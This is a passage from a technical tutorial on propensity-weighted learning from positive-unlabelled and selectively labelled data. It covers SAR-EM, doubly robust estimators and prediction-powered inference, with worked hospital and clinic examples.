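A hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, and 400 patients in each group have a disease. Doctors record 80% of the cases in group A but only 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Propensity | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 on average |
| Recorded positives | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Recorded positives divided by 0.5 | 640 | 160 | 800 |
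| Recorded positives divided by the group's propensity | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Dividing by the average propensity gives the right total but the wrong number for each group. If a classifier receives only the group as a feature, this correction raises its estimated chance of disease to 64% for every patient in group A. It predicts "positive" for all 1,000 of them and is wrong about 600. Without the correction, the estimates would be 32% and 8%, and the classifier would correctly predict "negative" for both groups.

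The weighted loss counts each recorded positive in group B as 5 positives and −4 negatives. The 80 recorded positives therefore count as 400 positives and reduce the number of negatives to 920 − 320 = 600. In group A the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, which also give 400 positives and 680 − 80 = 600 negatives. Without the negative weights, group B would have 400 positives and 920 negatives, so its estimated share of positives would be 30% instead of 40%.

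The error is even more serious if the hospital wants to find undiagnosed patients. The chance that an *unmarked* patient is positive is

η̃(x)(1 − e(x)) / [e(x)(1 − η̃(x))]

This is 12% in group A (80 of 680) and 35% in group B (320 of 920), so the hospital should look in group B first. Using the average propensity of 0.5 for everyone would give 47% for group A and 9% for group B, and the hospital would wrongly look in group A first.

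Jeong and colleagues applied this formula to UK Biobank, but replaced the constant c in Elkan and Noto's derivation with a propensity that depends on the features. They counted a participant as positive if either the medical record or the blood test indicated the disease, which made ρ₋ zero by construction. The blood tests let them estimate the propensity directly.

### The price of low propensities

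A true positive contributes 1/e to the corrected count with probability e, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is 1, and the variance is

e × (1/e)² − 1 = (1 − e)/e

Each positive with propensity e adds a variance of (1 − e)/e to the corrected count, which is 0.25 in group A and 4 in group B. With 400 positives in each group, the corrected counts have standard deviations of 10 and 40, so the 95% ranges are about 400 ± 20 and 400 ± 80. At a propensity of 0.01, the range would be about 400 ± 390. In the weighted loss, the randomness in whether a positive is marked adds a variance of (1 − e)/e times (ℓ(t, +1) − ℓ(t, −1))².

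Bekker and colleagues printed an error bound that contains no propensity. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted estimate of a fixed classifier's risk is within

L √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of its risk on the true labels, where L is the largest value of the ordinary loss and n is the number of cases.

Group B is a counterexample to the printed bound. A classifier that predicts "positive" for all 1,000 patients has a risk of 0.6 under the 0–1 loss. Under the bound, the weighted estimate should fall within 0.043 of this value at least 95% of the time. But the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.04, so about 29% of samples fall outside the bound. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if each case's weighted loss had a range of at most L, but for a positive the range can be as large as L/e. Here a marked patient has a weighted loss of −4 and an unmarked one has a weighted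 loss of 1. Dividing the bound by the smallest propensity makes it valid and raises it to 0.21 in this example. The mistake doesn't affect the proof that the loss is unbiased.

Coudray and colleagues note that the earlier work did not discuss how the propensity affects the bound. They proved that, if the model can represent the Bayes classifier and every propensity is at least e_min, minimising the weighted 0–1 loss gives an expected excess error of at most

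κ √(V / (n e_min))

where V measures the flexibility of the model and κ is a constant. With a minimum propensity of 0.2, the guarantee therefore needs five times as many cases as it would with complete labels. The excess error can shrink faster, roughly as 1/(n e_min), if η(x) never comes close to 1/2. They also proved lower bounds that match these rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the faster one, so no other method can do much better in the worst case. When propensities vary, the lower bound assumes that the model has hard distinctions to learn where the propensity is near its minimum. A few rarely recorded cases in an easy region may do much less harm.

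As with the unbiased loss for class-conditional noise, a large network can memorise the marked cases, and the negative weights then push the estimated loss for negatives below zero. For the constant-rate case, Kiryo and colleagues proposed in 2017 to stop this part of the estimate from going negative. This makes the estimate slightly biased but reduces overfitting in flexible models.

### Wrong propensities

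If we use an estimate ê in place of e, Bekker and colleagues show that the bias of the estimated risk is

(1/n) Σ (1 − eᵢ/êᵢ) (ℓ(tᵢ, +1) − ℓ(tᵢ, −1))

with the sum taken over the true positives. They define bias as the true risk minus the average estimate, so the sign is the reverse of the usual one. Wrong propensities for negatives do no harm, because negatives never have marks to weight.

The formula depends on the ratio e/ê, so underestimating a propensity causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. In group B, where the true propensity is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 gives 200 positives instead of 400, while an estimate of 0.1 gives 800. An estimate of 0.05 gives 1,600 positives among 1,000 patients, which is impossible. The error from overestimating is limited because the highest possible estimate, ê = 1, still gives the 80 recorded positives.

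Confident predictions also increase the bias, because they make the two losses in the formula differ more. A lower limit on ê reduces the variance by preventing the most extreme weights, but it undercounts positives wherever the true propensity is below the limit.

### Why the marks do not reveal the propensity

As with other feature-dependent noise, many explanations fit the labels equally well, because the marks determine only the product e(x)η(x). For example, e(x) = 1 everywhere fits any set of marks, so goodness of fit alone cannot rule it out. *Modeling PU Learning Using Probabilistic Logic Programming* makes the related criticism that some realistic labelling models are too general to separate the effects of the class from those of the labelling.

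Even a constant propensity c cannot be identified without a further assumption. As with anchor points, it is enough that some cases are certain to be positive, since η̃ = c for those cases. Bekker and colleagues list several versions of this assumption. The strongest is that the classes do not overlap, and the weakest is that the negatives' feature distribution is not a mixture that includes the positives' distribution. The weakest version is one half of mutual irreducibility, and the other half is not needed because ρ₋ is already known to be zero.

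Outside information is a safer source for the propensity. A hospital's testing protocol may specify it, or an audited sample can show what share of each kind of positive had already been recorded.

Bekker and Davis suggest assuming that labelling depends on fewer features than the class does. This is plausible if some features became available only after the labelling or were raw sensor readings that labellers could not interpret. For example, the propensity might depend only on whether a patient is in group A or B, while a blood test helps to predict the disease. The propensity is then constant within each group, so methods that assume a constant propensity can estimate it there.

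Each group still needs its own examples that are certain to be positive. If some blood-test results always indicate the disease, the share of patients with those results who are marked is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Bekker and Davis give the example of classifying web pages as commercial. A page with a "buy" button is always commercial, whatever tags the labeller saw when choosing which pages to mark.

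Splitting the data this way soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features that affect labelling produce 1,024 groups, and a continuous feature such as age has to be cut into bands. Similar groups also probably have similar propensities, but estimating each group separately makes no use of this.

### SAR-EM

SAR-EM, which Bekker and Davis introduced, fits a classifier f(x) and a propensity model ê(x) together. The user specifies which features may affect the propensity. The method then alternates between two steps:

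1. Estimate each unmarked case's chance of being positive, f(1 − ê)/(1 − fê). Marked cases have a chance of 1.
2. Refit the classifier with these chances as weights, then refit the propensity model to predict the marks, giving each case a weight equal to its chance of being positive.

In group B, the correct values f = 0.4 and ê = 0.2 give each unmarked patient a 0.32/0.92, or about 35%, chance of being positive. The solution ê = 1 fits the marks equally well but makes that chance zero. The first version of SAR-EM lowered the estimated propensities a little in every round to avoid this solution.

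Bekker and colleagues recommend retraining the final classifier with the weighted loss if the classes overlap. They warn against filling in the missing classes with the classifier's own predictions and then minimising the resulting expected loss. A classifier that predicts "positive" for everyone would then achieve a loss of zero, because it would be scored against its own predictions.

Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight data sets, including medical records, census data and newsgroup posts. They added four artificial yes-or-no features to each data set and let two or four of them control the propensity, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Across 25 runs per data set, SAR-EM ranked cases significantly better than two constant-rate methods and better than treating unmarked cases as negative (p < 0.01). Treating unmarked cases as negative sometimes beat the constant-rate methods. They explain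 that a constant-rate method adds positives to reach the right number, but can add them among the wrong cases, as happened with group A.

Their evidence that SAR-EM recovers the propensities is weaker. They call the estimates very accurate because the mean squared error was below 0.1 on every data set except one about mushrooms. But always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.09 when the propensities lie between 0.2 and 0.8. They do report that many of the errors were close to zero. They also tested the method under favourable conditions, by specifying which features controlled the labelling.

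### Two assumptions that identify the propensity

Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues proved in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022) that having some examples that are certain to be positive is not enough to identify a propensity that can vary freely with x. They proposed two sets of assumptions that are enough.

In their *local certainty* scenario, the features determine the class of every case. (Bekker and Davis use the same term for the weaker assumption that some cases are certain.) Every positive then has η = 1, so e(x) = η̃(x), and a model that predicts the marks also estimates the propensity. This assumption may suit photographs, since the pixels usually show whether an object is present. It also implies that any case with a nonzero chance of being marked is positive, but with limited data it is hard to tell a propensity of 0.01 from zero.

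In the *probabilistic gap* scenario, classes may overlap, but the propensity is proportional to the chance of being positive, e(x) = kη(x). Labellers might behave this way if they mostly overlook objects that are blurred or partly hidden. Then η̃ = kη², and if some cases are certain to be positive (η = 1), k is the highest value of η̃. If k = 0.64, a case with η̃ = 0.16 has η = √(0.16/0.64) = 0.5 and a propensity of 0.32.

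The exact proportionality matters because assuming only that η̃ ranks cases in the same order as η leaves many solutions, such as η = η̃^(1/N) and e = η̃^((N−1)/N) for any whole number N above 1. With η̃ = 0.16, N = 2 gives η = 0.40 and N = 4 gives η = 0.63.

Gerych and colleagues tested the methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC and on Yelp reviews, with artificial labelling of two kinds. In one, they sorted the positives into 20 bins and gave each bin a random propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. In the other, the propensity was proportional to η. The table shows the average absolute error of the estimated propensities:

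| Data and labelling | Local certainty | Probabilistic gap | SAR-EM | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, random propensities | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Photographs, e = kη | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Reviews, random propensities | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Reviews, e = kη | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Each method did best when the labelling matched its own assumption. With random propensities, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of about 0.2, so only local certainty was clearly better than that guess on both data sets.

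Choosing the wrong scenario can greatly increase the error rate. With e = kη labelling, classifiers trained on Adult, a set of census records, had an error rate of 25% using the probabilistic gap method and 75% using local certainty. With random propensities, local certainty had the lowest error rate, at 35%. But only 24% of the cases in the usual version of Adult are positive, so predicting "negative" for every case would have produced fewer errors.

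### Testing whether the rate is constant

Methods that let the propensity vary can be less accurate and slower to train when the propensity is in fact constant. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared one such method with one that assumes a constant propensity, using seven data sets with a constant propensity of 0.5. The constant-propensity method was more accurate on four and tied on one. The other method took about 3 to 14 times as long to train. On small images from CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81% with the constant-propensity method and 72% with the other.

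They therefore proposed a test of the constant-rate assumption, under which the marked cases have the same feature distribution as all positives. The test requires the true share of positives and has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the marks.
2. Form a set of presumed positives from the marked cases and the highest-scoring unmarked ones, adding enough to match the known share of positives.
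3. Give artificial marks to random members of this set, at the average rate, and repeat this 300 times.
4. Reject a constant rate if the real marks differ from the set as a whole more than nearly all of the artificial marks do.

The version that Teisseyre and colleagues recommend uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare each feature separately. It kept false rejections within the intended 5% on all seven data sets, but its power varied a lot. When the propensity followed the same combination of features that predicts the class, the test detected a moderate effect in 95% of trials on breast-cancer data but in only 6% on an image-segmentation data set. Overestimating the share of positives often caused false rejections.

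The test also depends on correctly identifying the unmarked positives. In the two-group example, the classifier would score group A higher, so all 400 added cases would come from group A. Group A would then make up 90% of the presumed positives but 80% of the marked cases, and the test would correctly reject a constant propensity. But a constant propensity of 0.5 would produce the same marks if 64% of group A and 16% of group B were positive, and the test would then reject it wrongly. When classes overlap this much, no test based only on the marks and the overall share of positives can distinguish the two explanations.

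### Learning without estimating e(x)

Some methods avoid propensities. If η̃ ranks cases in the same order as η, we need only find the threshold on η̃ that gives the right decisions. In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) combine a new assumption about labelling with results from robust statistics. They show that the assumption is more general than several earlier ones, and report better predictions and shorter run times than existing methods.

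No single threshold works when unequal propensities change the order of the cases. In the two-group example, a patient in group B with η = 0.9 has a lower η̃ than a patient in group A with η = 0.4 (0.18 versus 0.32).

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, use two unlabelled data sets, one from the original population and one from the population where the classifier will be used. Their methods allow the marked positives to be unrepresentative in any way, provided that the negatives have the same feature distribution in both populations. This could suit spam detection if spammers change their methods while ordinary email stays much the same.

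### Recommendations, clicks and tags

Recommender systems also use propensities, but their data are not always positive-unlabelled. Bekker and colleagues note that people leave both good and bad ratings, so every kind of rating has some chance of appearing. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting can then work without negative weights.

A click is closer to a positive mark, because a user who doesn't click may never have seen the result. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel used this idea for search engines in 2017. If users look at the fifth result 20% of the time, each click on it counts as five. Weighting the clicks is enough because their objective adds up the positions of only the relevant results, so an unclicked result adds nothing and there are no false negatives to subtract.

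Search engines can also learn the propensities by experiment. If they swap two results at random for some users, the relevance of each result stays the same, so any difference in its click rate comes from its position. This gives the ratio between the propensities of the two positions, which is enough for training because multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change which ranking is best.

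*Extreme multi-label classification* attaches a few tags to each item from a list of thousands or millions. Nobody checks every tag, so many correct ones are missing. Jain, Prabhu and Varma proposed a propensity for each tag in 2016:

p = 1 / (1 + C(m + B)^(−A)), with C = (ln N − 1)(B + 1)^A

Here m is the number of items with the tag, N is the number of items in the data set, and A and B are constants, usually set to 0.55 and 1.5. Rare tags get low propensities and therefore high weights. Researchers use these weights in training and in *propensity-scored precision*, which counts each correctly predicted tag 1/p times. As with clicks, this measure counts only positives and needs no subtraction.

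Schultheis and colleagues argued in 2022 that this approach is sound in theory but questionable as commonly used. A tag may be rare because labellers overlook it or because it applies to few items. The formula uses only the tag's count, so it gives both kinds of tag the same extra weight, even though the second kind has no missing labels to correct for.

The formula also depends on the size of the data set. A tag on 1,000 out of a million items has a propensity of 0.68. In a random 1% of the same data, it would appear on about 10 out of 10,000 items and have a propensity of 0.22, even though the labellers missed the same share of the items it applies to.

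## Labels collected for only some cases

If doctors record negative test results as well as positive ones, an untested patient leaves a visible gap instead of passing for healthy. Suppose that every label they do record is correct. Let C be 1 for a case that has a label and 0 for a case that doesn't. The selection probability is

π(x) = P(C = 1 | X = x)

Unlike the labelling propensity e(x), which concerns only true positives, π(x) covers both classes. Inverse propensity weighting gives each labelled case the weight 1/π(x). It requires two conditions:

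- *Independence*: C ⊥ Y | X. Among cases with the same features, the labelled ones have the same share of positives as the unlabelled ones.
- *Overlap*: π(x) > 0 for every x that occurs. No kind of case goes entirely unlabelled.

The weighted loss then has the clean risk as its average:

E[(C/π(X)) ℓ(f(X), Y) | X] = (π(X)/π(X)) E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X]

E[(C/π(X)) ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = R(f)

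Independence is why we can split the average of C times the loss into a product in the first line, and overlap prevents division by zero. No weights are negative, because labelled negatives can represent unlabelled ones. Surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others need the same correction, and *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* notes that the weights are then called sampling weights.

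### Two groups with unequal selection

Suppose a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients and tests far more of the healthier group.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Selection probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 on average |
| Labelled cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Labelled positives | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Labelled positives divided by the selection probability | 200 | 600 | 800 |

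Among the labelled patients, 280 out of 1,000 are positive, or 28%. Weighting gives 800 out of 2,000, or 40%, which is the true share.

For any quantity, the average among the selected cases minus the average among all cases equals the quantity's covariance with C, divided by P(C = 1). Here the covariance is 0.14 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.06, so the gap is −0.06 / 0.5 = −0.12, or −12 percentage points.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) used this identity to study tests of whether a language model's written reasoning determines its answer. Evaluators edit a step of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. Some evaluators score only the problems that the model originally answered correctly. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, that restriction raised GLM-5.3's score by 7.4 points. Pan and Pan didn't need weights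 because they could score every problem and drop the restriction.

### When weights are unnecessary

Within each group, the labelled patients give the correct rate, which is 160/800 = 20% in one and 120/200 = 60% in the other. Independence guarantees this because it implies that P(Y = +1 | X = x, C = 1) = η(x). A classifier that receives the group as a feature and can fit both rates therefore needs no weights. Similarly, *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* states that dropping incomplete cases is valid in regression if the chance of being complete doesn't depend on the outcome, given the features in the model.

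Weighting can even do harm in this situation, because a few heavily weighted cases make the estimates less stable. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted labels by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 1.25 and 5, the clinic's 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted ones.

Population averages do need weights, as the 28% figure shows, and so do evaluation scores. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of group A and 60% of group B. Its accuracy is 84% on the labelled patients but 75% on all patients. The score needs weights however well the classifier was trained, because it is an average over patients, and the labelled patients have a different mix of the two groups from the whole population.

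A misspecified model, which cannot fit η(x), also needs weights. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, whose risks of a disease are 10%, 10% and 40%. A straight line in age, fitted to everyone, gives risks of 5%, 20% and 35%. If the labels cover 90% of the two younger groups but only 10% of the old, an unweighted line gives 8%, 14% and 21%. It fits the younger groups better and the old worse, because few of the old have labels. Weighting recovers the line that best fits the whole population. A curve would fit better than either line and would not need weights.

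The same problem arises when the classifier lacks a feature that affected selection. If the clinic's classifier doesn't receive the group, it learns a risk of 28% for everyone instead of 40%. The clinic can correct this by using the group to calculate the weights, even if the classifier never receives it.

Which labels are missing can itself be informative. An expert may leave a case unlabelled because its features make it hard to classify, so the unlabelled cases cluster near the boundary between the classes. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification*, show that with enough data, a model of both the classes and the missingness can have a lower error rate than one trained on complete labels. But this requires a correct model of how experts decide which cases to label. If missingness depends only weakly on difficulty, the missing labels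 can take away more information than their pattern provides.

### Clipped and normalised weights

If π(x) is 0.01, one label counts for 100 cases, and a single unusual patient can change the result. *Clipping* replaces any selection probability below some floor with the floor. In the clinic, a floor of 0.25 would reduce group B's weight from 5 to 4. The 120 labelled positives in that group would count as 480 instead of 600, and the estimated share of positives would fall from 40% to 34%. As with labelling propensities, clipping reduces variance but adds some bias.

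An estimate with *normalised weights* divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. The clipped weights sum to 1,000 + 800 = 1,800, so the estimate becomes 680/1,800 = 38%. Normalising also helps without clipping. If the clinic happens to test 240 patients in group B and 144 are positive, the weighted number of positives is 200 + 720 = 920, which is 46% of 2,000 patients but 42% of the summed weights. The normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but it keeps an estimated share between 0 and 1 and requires the selection probabilities only up to a constant factor.

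In practice, π(x) is often unknown. If the clinic estimated it from its own records, it would find that it had tested 24% of group B. The 144 positives would then count as 144/0.24 = 600, and the chance error would disappear. Surprisingly, estimated selection probabilities can give more precise answers than the true ones, as Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) discuss in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. They assume that the model of π(x) has the right form, and a wrong model can bias the result.

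### The doubly robust estimator

Another way to handle missing labels is to fill them in with a model's predictions. This avoids large weights, but any error in the predictions goes straight into the result. The *doubly robust* estimator combines predictions with weights. Code positives as 1 and negatives as 0, and let m(x) be a prediction of η(x). Each case then receives the value

m(x) + (C/π̂(x)) × (Y − m(x))

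where π̂(x) is the estimated selection probability. An unlabelled case receives just the prediction. A labelled case also receives a weighted correction for the prediction's error, which stands in for the errors on similar unlabelled cases.

Under the independence condition, the average of this value at x differs from η(x) by

(1 − π(x)/π̂(x)) × (m(x) − η(x))

The product is zero if either the selection probability or the prediction is right. In the clinic, suppose the prediction is 28% for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. With the correct selection probabilities, the estimator still gives 20% for group A and 60% for group B. If π̂ is wrongly 0.5 for everyone but the predictions are 20% and 60%, the average is again the correct 40%. If both are wrong in these ways, the average is 28%, the same as the raw share. When both are only slightly wrong, the errors multiply, so a prediction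 off by 10 points and a ratio π/π̂ off by 10% give an error of one point.

*StruMPL* (Asiyabi, Molina-Valero and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator as the training target for a neural network that maps forest biomass, the mass of living plant matter, from satellite data. Less than 1% of the training data has biomass labels, which come from field plots, and surveyors tend to avoid inaccessible and degraded forest. The network also estimates the selection probabilities, with a floor of 0.1. Asiyabi and colleagues had to stop the main loss from adjusting these probabilities, because the network could otherwise have lowered its loss by raising them all to 1, which would have removed the correction.

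In tests on Spanish plots, the doubly robust loss reduced the bias in high-biomass forest by about 54%. Some bias is to be expected because independence holds only approximately, as Asiyabi and colleagues acknowledge. Hard-to-reach places may differ in biomass from accessible places that look the same in satellite data.

### When the decision-maker knows more than the data

Inverse propensity weighting cannot correct for a group with no labels. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) discusses this problem for models that predict the safety of new drug candidates. If chemists never test the candidates that look dangerous, π(x) is zero for them, and the test results provide no evidence of how dangerous they are. Estimating their risk requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

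A failure of independence is harder to notice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, from a 2017 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court wants to predict which defendants would miss their trial, but it can observe this only for those a judge releases. The judge may also base this decision on information missing from the data, such as a defendant's behaviour in court.

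Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss their trial. Weighting by the record gives an estimated rate of 20% for all 100. But if the judge was good at spotting unreliable people, the other 40 would have missed trial more often. The data are consistent with any number of missed trials among those 40, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. Reporting such a range is called *partial identification*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a range when the judge may have had extra information, and gives a single answer only under the independence and overlap conditions. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the average loss among the worst cases, and identifies which further outcomes would narrow them most for a given cost.

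Differences between decision-makers can also narrow the range. If judges receive similar defendants and the most lenient one releases 90 out of 100, only 10 outcomes are unknown, and the range is 10 points wide instead of 40. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to evaluate algorithms. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) contrasts their approach with filling in every missing outcome. It studies a similar problem after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe.

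The ECG study by Schubert and colleagues shows that selection can do worse than shift an average: it can reverse a model's ranking of patients. In their simulation, a single feature x, which can be thought of as how abnormal the ECG looks, runs from 0 to 1. Some disease becomes more common as x rises, but 70% of cases are of a kind that is unrelated to x. Doctors also see a clinical sign that the model doesn't receive. It is present in 90% of patients with the invisible kind of disease and in 10% of everyone else. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Without it, they test 5% of patients at x = 0, rising to 90% at x = 1. These settings imply the following shares of patients with disease:

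| | Normal ECG (x = 0) | Abnormal ECG (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

Patients with normal ECGs rarely get tested unless they have a sign of a disease that ECGs don't show, so most of those tested have that disease. A model trained on tested patients therefore learns to predict high risk from a normal ECG. When Schubert and colleagues applied such a model to untested patients, its AUC was 0.378, worse than guessing.

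They then tried to correct the model with inverse-odds weights, (1 − π)/π, which make the labelled cases represent the unlabelled ones instead of the whole population. Weights based on x alone left the AUC at 0.378. As with wrong labels, weights that depend only on x cannot change the share of positives at any given x, which stays at 75% at x = 0. "Oracle" weights, which used the true testing probabilities given x and the hidden sign, raised the AUC to 0.638, although the model still predicted from x alone. Unweighted training on only the visible kind of disease gave the same AUC, but this requires labels that distinguish the two kinds.

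Schubert and colleagues compared the weights only in the simulation, but they found a similar reversal in real ECGs. Three models trained on catheterized patients had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting who received a stent or bypass surgery, but only 0.381 to 0.478 for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients. The two outcomes differ, which could explain part of the drop. But models trained at a Chinese hospital to detect three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for the same events in the same patients, so the ECGs do contain information about those events. A model trained at the same hospital to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of only 0.310.

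### Audits with known probabilities

Researchers can guarantee both conditions by choosing at random which labels to collect. They then know π(x), and nobody's private judgement can influence it. Expert labels are expensive, however, so a random sample is usually small. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, adds cheap machine labels to make better use of it:

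1. A machine, such as a language model, labels every document.
2. Experts label a random sample. The chance of selection may depend on the machine's label or the document's features, but it must be known and above zero for every document.
3. A model g predicts the expert label from the machine label and the features. For each document, researchers use a version of g that they trained on other documents.
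4. Each document receives the value g + (C/π)(Y − g), which replaces the true label in the analysis.

This is the doubly robust formula with the true π in place of the estimate π̂, so the factor 1 − π/π̂ is zero and the result is unbiased however inaccurate g is. The formula does not need a model of the machine's errors, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula requires the error rates to be the same in the calibration and test sets.

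Suppose a language model marks 32% of 10,000 posts as hateful. Experts label a random 500 of them. The model marked 150 of these (30%) as hateful and the experts mark 120 (24%), disagreeing with the model on 50 posts. The model's share is 6 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 6 from 32 gives an estimate of 26% for all the posts. The margin of error is about ±2.9 points, compared with ±3.7 for the experts' labels alone. The experts' figure of 24% is lower partly because the model marked a smaller share of the sample than of all the posts.

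This simple version, which adds the average correction to the average machine label, is called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) and comes from a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. To estimate a classifier's risk the same way, researchers calculate the average loss using machine labels, then add the average of the expert-label loss minus the machine-label loss on the expert-labelled cases.

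Egami and colleagues tested their method, design-based supervised learning, on 18 data sets. On a misinformation task, the language model's labels were 78% accurate, but the share of misinformation estimated from them was off by 9 points, and the nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 expert labels, design-based supervised learning removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, against 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the machine labels were only 57% accurate, its typical error was 4.9 points, against 5.0 for the expert labels alone. With this method, poor machine labels therefore have little effect on the error.

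Plain PPI can be less precise than using the expert labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when experts label only a small share of cases, plain PPI is more precise only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the true labels. PPI++, the variant mentioned earlier for language-model judges, avoids this problem in large samples.

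The original PPI also assumes that every case has the same chance of an expert label. If experts mostly label easy cases, their corrections will be too small for the rest. Zou and colleagues therefore add inverse propensity weights to PPI, which allows the labelled cases to differ from the others in their features (*covariate shift*). In 2,500 simulations of 50,000 cases each, with known selection probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, they estimated the share of positives and the true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC of a score. The confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, even when random numbers replaced the predictions.

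Researchers can use a classifier's own outputs as the machine labels when they estimate its AUC. Zou and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for its mean squared error, because a prediction compared with itself always has zero error.

The guarantees also depend on training the prediction model on different cases from those used to correct it. Song and colleagues showed this with data on housing prices at 46,418 locations. When they trained the model partly on the same labelled cases they later used to correct it, the errors on those cases looked too small. In the worst setting, 90% confidence intervals for three of the four regression coefficients contained the true value about half the time. With separate training data, coverage stayed close to 90%.

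Machine predictions do not correct the bias that arises when the chance of having a label depends on the outcome. Song and colleagues made expensive locations 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label as cheaper ones. Every method they tried gave biased coefficients, including five versions of PPI and an ordinary analysis of the labelled cases. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. The predictions covered every location, but the corrections to them came from a labelled sample with too many expensive ones.

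A random audit can select some cases with higher probability than others. In *active inference*, researchers choose these probabilities to make the estimate as precise as possible, for example by sending experts more of the cases on which the machine is likely to be wrong. The best probabilities are usually unknown in advance. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that estimating them from the same data creates dependence between cases, which makes confidence intervals harder to calculate.

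Cheaper labellers can also carry out the audit, with experts reviewing a random subset of it. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice. They use the experts' decisions to correct the ordinary labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the machine's. If a document has a 10% chance of entering the audit and then a 25% chance of expert review, an expert's correction counts 1/(0.1 × 0.25) = 40 times. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert decisions alone, when the ordinary labels were informative. Experts may concentrate on documents where the ordinary labellers disagree, but they must also review a random share of those where the labellers agree, since two people can make the same mistake.

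## Labels that are both wrong and selectively collected

Weighting for missing labels assumes that the collected labels are correct, and the methods that correct wrong labels rely on the labelled cases being representative. A clinic has both missing and wrong labels if it tests only some of its patients and the test is sometimes wrong.

The clinic from the previous section has two groups of 1,000 patients. Suppose its test misses 30% of the patients who are truly positive and wrongly flags 10% of those who are truly negative.

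| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Selection probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 on average |
| Tested patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| True positives among them | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Positive results | 176 | 92 | 268 |
| Positive results divided by the selection probability | 220 | 460 | 680 |

The true share of positives is 40%, but only 26.8% of the results are positive. Weighting alone gives 680/2,000 = 34%, the share of positive results the clinic would get if it tested everyone. Noise correction alone gives (0.268 − 0.1)/0.6 = 28%, the true share among the tested patients. Using both gives (0.34 − 0.1)/0.6 = 40%.

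To train a classifier, we multiply the unbiased loss by the weight. A positive result in group B then counts as 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 positives and −2.5 negatives, and a negative result counts as −0.83 positives and 5.83 negatives. The 92 positive and 108 negative results add up to 690 − 90 = 600 positives, which is the correct total. But label noise makes the estimate less precise, increasing the margin of error for group B's share from about ±7 points with 200 perfect labels to ±11.5.

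An analyst can also correct the same gap twice. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies records that list every untested patient as negative, and describes this as a variation of selective labels or of measurement error. If the clinic had a perfect test but kept such records, 120 of group B's 600 true positives would be recorded as positive. We could call this a selection probability of 0.2 or a ρ₊ of 0.8, and dividing the 120 by 0.2 would correct it either way. Dividing twice would give 3,000 positives among 1,000 patients.

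### Decisions that change the outcome and the record

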